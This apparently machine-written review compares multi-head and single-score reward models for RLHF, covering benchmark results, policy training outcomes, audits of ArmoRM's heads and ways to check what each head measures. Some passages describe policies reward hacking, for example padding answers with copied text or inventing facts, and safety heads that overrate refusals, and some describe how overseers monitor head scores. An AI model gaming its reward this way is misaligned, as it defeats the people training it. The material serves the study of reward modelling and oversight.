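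One problem with the experiment as a test of splitting the reward is that the baseline gave one reward at the end of the answer, while two of the three reward models gave one after every sentence or part of a sentence. More frequent rewards make it easier to learn which words caused a low score. The researchers showed this in an experiment on toxic language, where they rewarded only one attribute. Rewarding each sentence cut GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.081, while rewarding the whole text cut it only to 0.130. More frequent rewards could also explain some or all of the gain in question answering.

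The baseline's reward model was also weak. It predicted people's overall choices with 57.2% accuracy, not far above chance, whereas the completeness model reached 70.9% on its narrower question. The difference supports the argument that narrow questions produce cleaner labels, but the baseline policy was also easy to beat because it was trained on such a weak reward.

The researchers then removed one reward at a time. Without the relevance reward, answers became about 75% longer, because the policy copied large chunks of the passages to improve its completeness score. Without the factuality reward, the policy gave short answers, ignored the passages and made things up. Rewarding the missing quality prevented this reward hacking in both cases, but a single reward that covered all three qualities might have worked too.

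Later policy experiments haven't settled the question. Most of GPRL's lead came from its richer preference model rather than from keeping the dimensions separate. VL-MDR's accuracy advantage nearly disappeared in the trained policies.

### The standings on RewardBench 2

Public leaderboards show whether the best reward models need several heads, though they don't control for other differences between models. The table takes its scores for ArmoRM and the older 8B Skywork model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and the rest from Malik and colleagues.

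| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | One score | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, 72B | AI judge with written tests | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 27B | One score | 75.3 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | One score | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 19 heads and a gating network | 66.5 |

These scores are from 2025. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, so the AI judges' rankings are probably out of date.

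ArmoRM's 17.6-point deficit against Skywork-Reward-V2 is very weak evidence about the effect of using several heads, because the Skywork model has a newer backbone and was trained on 26 million preference pairs. The useful experiment would be to train a version with attribute heads on the same data, but nobody has published one. ArmoRM is also only one multi-head model, and an old one. It did better than the 8B Skywork model of its own generation on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge substance when style varies. In the hardest setting, ArmoRM scored 55.8 and that Skywork model scored 49.3. The newer Skywork model scores 86.5, and ArmoRM's correction for length may explain its lead over the older one.

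Liu and colleagues at Skywork attribute their success to careful data selection. Adding 12 million unselected pairs to their starting set brought almost no improvement, but about 290,000 selected pairs, less data than ArmoRM used, were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters.

The researchers did use attributes when making the labels. For each pair, a language model listed the qualities a user would want and wrote a short guideline for judging that case. Choices from annotators who saw only the conversation and the responses raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. With the lists and guidelines, the score rose to 72.1, and when annotators could also use search engines and other tools, it rose to 74.2. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and the sets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, so only the last gain is clearly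 larger than the noise. Still, the results suggest that attributes can help people make a better overall choice while the reward model still gives a single score.

In the same paper, the researchers are sceptical of changes to the loss or the architecture. Among reward models derived from the 27B Gemma 2, the original Skywork version had a higher average across benchmarks than every variant with a modified loss. The researchers point out that this comparison covers only one family of models, and their own model won. One variant, LDL-Reward, came close, averaging 71.0 to the original's 71.2. On RewardBench 2 alone, another variant called QRM, which predicts a distribution of rewards, beat the original by 76.7 to 75.3.

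### Judges that write out their reasons

An AI judge can consider many qualities without a head for any of them. LMUnit takes this furthest by breaking a request down into requirements and checking a response against each one, like a programmer running unit tests. The criteria can change with the prompt, whereas a set of reward heads is fixed during training.

On RewardBench 2, LMUnit was better than Skywork-Reward-V2 at spotting factual errors (87.2 to 84.6) and worse at checking precise instructions (54.4 to 66.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 in mathematics, far above Skywork's 77.6. The pattern was similar on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got every coding comparison right and averaged 86.2, while Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 80.0 but did better on questions of knowledge. Written reasoning seems to help most when a judge can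 work out the right answer.

Training a judge to explain its choices can also make it less accurate. HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators wrote a reason for each choice, and Wang and colleagues trained a 70B model to produce such reasons before giving a verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model that gave only the verdict scored 90.0. Every model in the earlier table that gave numerical scores did better than both. The researchers had fewer than 7,000 free-form examples, so a larger and more structured dataset might change the result.

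The main drawback of judges in policy training is the computation they need, since the reward model may have to score millions of responses. Scoring a response with a reward head takes about as much computation as generating one token. A judge that writes out its reasons can need to generate hundreds of tokens, and it is often a much larger model.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a later paper on rubrics (written marking criteria), tested judges on RewardBench 2 with and without a set of written evaluation skills. It left out one of the six categories and set aside 500 cases for developing the skills, so its scores can't be added to the table above.

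### What laboratories disclose

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues sort well-known reward models by training method. OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's work on HH-RLHF and Meta's Llama 3 used Bradley-Terry models. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and ArmoRM used regression on ratings. For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with no shared backbone.

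Nvidia's record is the most informative because the same group has published both kinds of model. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward predicted five attributes. Its successor in October 2024 was the single-score model that reached 94.1, and the group collected overall choices for HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues consider a single score more practical because nobody has to choose weights and the objectives can't conflict during training. They still recommend attribute regression for filtering training data, since a developer can keep every response rated above 3 for helpfulness.

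All these examples date from 2025 or earlier, and they don't reveal how laboratories train their current models.

### Whether better accuracy produces better policies

Most of the evidence for multi-head reward models concerns accuracy, so it matters whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

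Malik and colleagues examined this more closely with their own benchmark, RewardBench 2. Accuracy was a good guide for best-of-n sampling. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and the correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

The results for PPO were very different. They trained the same Tulu 3 8B policy with 17 of the reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO.

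| Reward models used for PPO | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately or unusually poor ones from that family | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from that family, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a difference of almost 19 points in accuracy made practically no difference to the policy. The most accurate reward models, in the last row, produced some of the worst policies, though they were the best of the 17 at best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should start from the same model family as the policy, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself.

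This complicates the case for several heads. A gain of one or two points, such as SMORM's over the best single-head alternative, would be too small to stand out from the differences in the first row of the table. SMORM's better results under PPO therefore need an explanation other than accuracy on RewardBench, such as more reliable scores on the unusual responses that a policy finds during training. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results can't show which reward models would have resisted hacking for longer.

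Skywork's experiments are more encouraging about accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with four of their reward models and averaged the results on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | 71.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 27B | 75.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
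| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 75.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models produced better policies in both columns. But the policies trained with the second and third reward models differ by 3.8 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen, even though those reward models have almost the same RewardBench 2 score. The researchers took the policies' prompts from the pool of preference data used for the V2 models. Some of V2's advantage may come from this overlap, since Malik and colleagues' policies did worse when the reward model had learned from prompts other than the policy's.

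The algorithm used to train the policy can matter more than any of this. Wang and colleagues used their 94.1 reward model with two algorithms, starting from the same 70B policy, which scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. PPO raised the score to 58.6. REINFORCE, a simpler method that compares four responses to each prompt and needs no value model, raised it to 85.0. REINFORCE sampled four times as many responses per step, and the resulting policy wrote longer answers. That policy also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, with 57.6 against 43.8 for PPO.

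The same paper includes a PPO run with an older Nvidia reward model trained on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. That policy scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, below its starting score. The low score can't be attributed to the attribute heads alone, because the older reward model also had a weaker backbone and different labels, and its policy had one round of PPO while the other had two.

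## Whether each head measures what its name says

A reward head takes its name from the labels it learned from, but it may not measure what the name says, even if it predicts those labels well. For example, if the safer response in the training data was usually a refusal, a "safety" head may have learned to recognise refusals. It may also have learned to measure length or react to the type of prompt.

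A misnamed head does little harm when a developer uses only the total score, because the total can still rank responses well. It does more harm when someone relies on the name, for example by giving the safety head more weight, limiting its score or monitoring it for signs of trouble.

### How prompts can mislead a head

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments from different kinds of conversation. Crowdworkers judging helpfulness asked for help with ordinary tasks, while those judging harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic mostly let them decide what the two words meant, according to its 2022 paper, reposted on HackerNoon as *helpful and harmless ai alignment training improves performance*.

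The harmlessness half contains only provocations. Suppose the safer response is a refusal in 90% of its pairs. A safety head trained on this half could rank 90% of the pairs correctly by always scoring refusals higher. For a question about painkillers, the same head would score "I can't discuss medicines" above response B, which states the maximum dose and might prevent an overdose.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt can't change a ranking by itself. The head learns a poor rule for comparing responses because that rule works well on the training prompts. If most responses to suspicious prompts are unsafe, a regression head can also learn to give every response to such a prompt a low safety score, including refusals.

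Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much this matters using a version of HH-RLHF with added synthetic labels, so that each pair of responses has one preference label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A training example "matches" if its label fits its prompt, such as a harmlessness label on a provocation. In the original data, every example matches. When only half match, the type of prompt doesn't predict which label comes with it.

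They trained three models on 30,000 examples at each setting:

- **Base:** one network receives the response's features and a tag for the objective, and outputs a score.
- **Multi-head:** a shared network feeds two separate heads, one for each objective.
- **Adversarial:** this adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared features. The shared network trains to defeat the guesser, which should remove information about the type of prompt.

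| Training examples that match | Base, mismatched test pairs | Multi-head, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Multi-head, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 67.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.0% |

With the original link intact, all three models did only slightly better than guessing on mismatched pairs, and using separate heads did not prevent this. Accuracy on matched pairs did not reveal the problem, since the multi-head model's 67.9% there was as high as it ever got. A developer who tests a safety head only on provocations could therefore miss it.

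Separate heads began to help once the training data contained some mismatched examples. The adversarial model did better still, but the multi-head model scored about the same (58.6%) when it had 6,000 mismatched examples to the adversarial model's 3,000. Hiding the type of prompt also has a drawback, because whether a request is dangerous can matter for judging the answer.

These models used frozen features from Llama 3 8B, so the experiment doesn't show what a trained backbone would learn. The synthetic labels may also contain errors, which would lower accuracy on mismatched pairs at every setting.

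Correlated attributes cause a similar problem. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated overall choices from UltraFeedback's ratings, with a weight of 1/4 on truthfulness and 3/4 on instruction-following. They hid the ratings from the reward model and tested it on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy was 64.5% when the attributes were uncorrelated in training, 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63.

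Only pairs on which the attributes disagree can show which one matters more. If the differences between responses follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is:

1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π

That is 50% at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9.

### Three ways to test a name

The simplest test is whether the head for an attribute gives a higher score to the response people choose when they compare responses on that attribute. A head must pass this test, but it can easily pass for the wrong reason, because responses that are better in one way tend to be better in others. A correctness head might therefore do well on a test of safety.

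A test of independence measures whether a head adds anything that the other heads don't. For each attribute in Multi-Head ProbeRM, Wang and colleagues removed the part of the head's scores that the other four heads' average could predict, and did the same with the labels. This is a better test than requiring low correlation between heads, which is too strict because the attributes themselves are correlated. What remained of each head's scores correlated most strongly with what remained of its own labels, at 0.59 to 0.79. These figures may be slightly too high, because they come from the same 1,200 responses used to choose the final version of each head.

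The most direct test is an edit that changes one attribute and leaves the rest alone. Simply comparing helpful with unhelpful responses can mislead, as *RATE* (2024) explains, because the two groups may also differ in length or tone. The quantity of interest is the average effect of the edit:

effect = average of (score with the attribute − score of the same response without it)

The effect of an edit may depend on its direction, so it is worth testing both edits that make good responses worse and edits that make bad ones better. No edit can perfectly isolate one quality. For example, deleting the maximum dose from response B makes it less safe, but also shorter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal edits intractable and approximates them with rewrites by a language model.

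For Multi-Head ProbeRM, Wang and colleagues had a language model degrade 200 good responses on each of the five attributes in turn, and people checked and corrected the edits. The heads score responses from 1 to 5.

| Attribute degraded | Average fall in the matching score | Responses whose matching score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 88.0% |
| Compliance | 0.633 | 95.5% |
| Clarity | 0.929 | 100.0% |
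| Coverage | 0.140 | 87.5% |
| Fidelity to context | 0.174 | 100.0% |

In every set, the matching head's score fell the most. This is good evidence that the heads differ, but weaker evidence that anyone could use them to diagnose a fault in a response. Edits to clarity lowered the compliance score by 0.858, more than the edits to compliance did, so a low compliance score might mean that a response is badly written. Introducing errors lowered the accuracy score by less than a sixth of a point, which would be easy to overlook.

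The language model that wrote the edits had also supplied half of the training labels, so its standard for poor clarity may match the clarity head's more closely than a person's would.

### An audit of ArmoRM's heads

In 2026 an independent researcher published an informal audit of all 19 ArmoRM heads. The audit used the raw scores, before ArmoRM's correction for length, and counted how often each head scored the response that people had chosen higher than the one they had rejected. To pass, a head had to do this on at least 65% of pairs, by a statistically significant margin. Only one head passed on HH-RLHF, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2.

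The auditor also built "targeted" pairs from HelpSteer2, in which one rating differed by at least 2 points and the other four differed by at most 1.

| Head | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, ordinary pairs | HelpSteer2, targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
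| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The auditor concluded that the heads work, and that HH-RLHF doesn't show this because its pairs differ in many ways at once. The auditor also cautioned that some of the targeted sets are small, with only 35 pairs for complexity, that ArmoRM's combined score can be good even if individual heads are not, and that a head can measure its attribute correctly while people choose for other reasons.

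However, the contrast between 1 head and 18 is exaggerated. Four of the five heads in the table score below 65% on ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs, so the count of 18 must use a looser standard. Three of the heads that failed on HH-RLHF still predicted people's choices better than chance. They were right on 57% to 61% of the 800 pairs, with a standard error under 2 points.

Random labelling errors could explain some poor results on HH-RLHF, but not a score of 38%, because they pull accuracy towards 50% and never below it. Cleanlab, which sells software for finding labelling errors, showed examples from the dataset in which the rejected response was plainly better.

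Labeling errors can't easily explain the safety head's 52% either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's best model reached 68% on matched pairs, so if errors were random, at most about 32% of the labels could be wrong. The safety head was right on 85% of RewardBench's pairs. With 32% of labels flipped, a head with 85% accuracy would still score 0.85 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.32 ≈ 63%.

The order of the data better explains the scores below 50%. The auditor took the first 800 pairs and assumed that they mixed helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. By default, HH-RLHF's files load in alphabetical order, which puts more than 42,000 harmlessness pairs first. Unless the auditor shuffled the data, people had probably judged all 800 pairs on harmlessness. The less harmful response is often a short refusal, so accurate helpfulness and verbosity heads should often score the other response higher.

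The audit also seems to have misnamed some of the heads. It reports results for "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but ArmoRM's published list has no heads with those names and only one head for safety. "Readability", the only head that passed on HH-RLHF, is meant to score computer code. The names in the table are probably right, because the complexity and verbosity heads responded strongly to the matching pairs.

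The safety results are hard to interpret. The head labelled "safety" picked the better response in 87% to 95% of RewardBench's refusal pairs, but the better response in those pairs is always a refusal, so a head that only detected refusals would also do well. The same head picked the better solution for 81% of mathematics problems, where safety is irrelevant. Either it tracks general quality, or the auditor put the "safety" label on the wrong head.

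HelpSteer2 is also a less independent test than the auditor believed, because ArmoRM learned five of its heads from the original HelpSteer, which used the same five rating scales. The strong result for verbosity shows that this head works on new responses, but not that it would agree with people who define verbosity differently.

The heads overlap a good deal. Of the 171 possible pairs of heads, 25 had correlations above 0.7, and the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.943. On the comparison pairs that targeted helpfulness, four other heads were right 71% or 72% of the time, against 67% for the helpfulness head. With about 200 comparison pairs, that gap could be due to chance, but the result provides no evidence that the helpfulness head measures helpfulness specifically.

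The auditor found that the heads' weights were nearly at right angles and suggested that the overlap in their scores comes from the backbone. Heads with weights at right angles can still have correlated scores. For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.9 and each head uses only a different one, the heads' weights are at right angles, but their scores also have a correlation of 0.9. The overlap may instead reflect correlations in the ratings that the heads learned to predict.

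### MRMBench: what the backbone contains

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) study a related question about reward models in general, using a benchmark called MRMBench. It has six tasks: harmlessness, with labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, and HelpSteer's five attributes. For each task, they freeze a reward model and train a small linear classifier (a probe) to predict the label from the backbone's features. The easy version has two labels per task, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

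A good result on MRMBench shows that the information is available in the features, but not that any reward head uses it. MRMBench can therefore test models with one head or many, but it can't confirm that a head measures what its name says.

The table gives accuracy on the easy version, as reported in the longer edition of the paper by Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025). URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average of the models they list.

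| Task | RM-Gemma-2B | ArmoRM | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 67.5% | 74.7% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 69.8% | 75.6% |
| Coherence | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 90.7% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.3% | 82.2% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences, though no model ranks high on every attribute. The figures support this conclusion for harmlessness, but much less for the other tasks. In the training data, 87% of complexity labels and 75% of verbosity labels belong to one class, and many models score exactly 90.9% on the complexity test and 82.2% on the verbosity test. A model would probably get those scores by always giving the most common answer. RM-Gemma-2B also scored 71.7% on helpfulness in both versions of the benchmark, as it would if its probe always answered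 "helpful".

If so, ArmoRM's probes did worse than a constant guess on five of the six tasks. This is probably due more to the probes than to ArmoRM. Each probe was trained on a single pass through the data in batches of 128, which allows only about 75 to 115 small updates. ArmoRM shares its frozen backbone with FsfairX, so the two should score the same. They differ by 1.5 points on helpfulness, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

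Scores on MRMBench predicted the quality of trained policies. Huo and colleagues trained ten single-score reward models, using two base models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and used each to train the same policy with PPO. For every attribute, the correlation between the probe's accuracy on the hard version of MRMBench and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. For overall quality, the average MRMBench score had a correlation of 0.89 with the win rate, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for the original RewardBench.

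That is encouraging, but the ten reward models differed mainly in size and amount of data. More data could improve every probe and every policy, producing high correlations even if the harmlessness probe didn't measure harmlessness specifically. A stricter test would check whether the harmlessness probe predicts a policy's harmlessness better than it predicts, for instance, the policy's coherence.

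The researchers also used the features to decide when to distrust a reward. They grouped labelled examples into clusters and had PPO skip any response whose features lay too far from every cluster. The policy's win rate against its starting model was 62.5%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when PPO skipped the same number of responses at random. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the figures come from a single run.

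Closeness to a harmlessness cluster doesn't show that the reward depends on harmlessness, although it has been interpreted that way, because the distance is calculated without the reward head. FsfairX's single head and ArmoRM's 19 heads use the same features, so a response would be equally close to the cluster in both models, even if they scored it differently. Distance is better understood as a warning that a response is unfamiliar.

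### Reading head scores during training

If the safety score rises steadily while a policy trains, the policy may be getting safer, refusing more often, or finding phrases that the head overrates. To find out which, an overseer can count refusals of harmless requests and ask people to compare the safety of the policy's latest responses. A small sample can be enough. If a head agrees with people on 80% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, small enough to tell that the head is doing better than chance. The overseer has to repeat these checks as training continues, because a head that worked on the policy's early responses may fail on later ones.

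Head scores are more useful for deciding which responses to read. If a new version of the policy scores higher on helpfulness and lower on safety, the responses whose scores changed most are a good place to start. The drift monitor in GPRL can help in a similar way by showing that one dimension has begun to dominate, although the dimensions have no names.

Breaking a reward into parts also explains less than it appears to. With Multi-Head ProbeRM, an overseer can see which scores made the reward high, but not what in the response made those scores high. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, has methods that credit each component of the backbone with the amount it adds to the score. In tests on two production reward models, those amounts didn't predict how much each component affected the result.

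An overseer should also keep at least one safety measure out of the reward. Training pushes the policy to exploit any head that contributes to its reward, so that head's score becomes less trustworthy as training goes on. A separate safety model is a better check if it learned from different data. If both learned from the same provocations, both may wrongly score a refusal as a safe answer.
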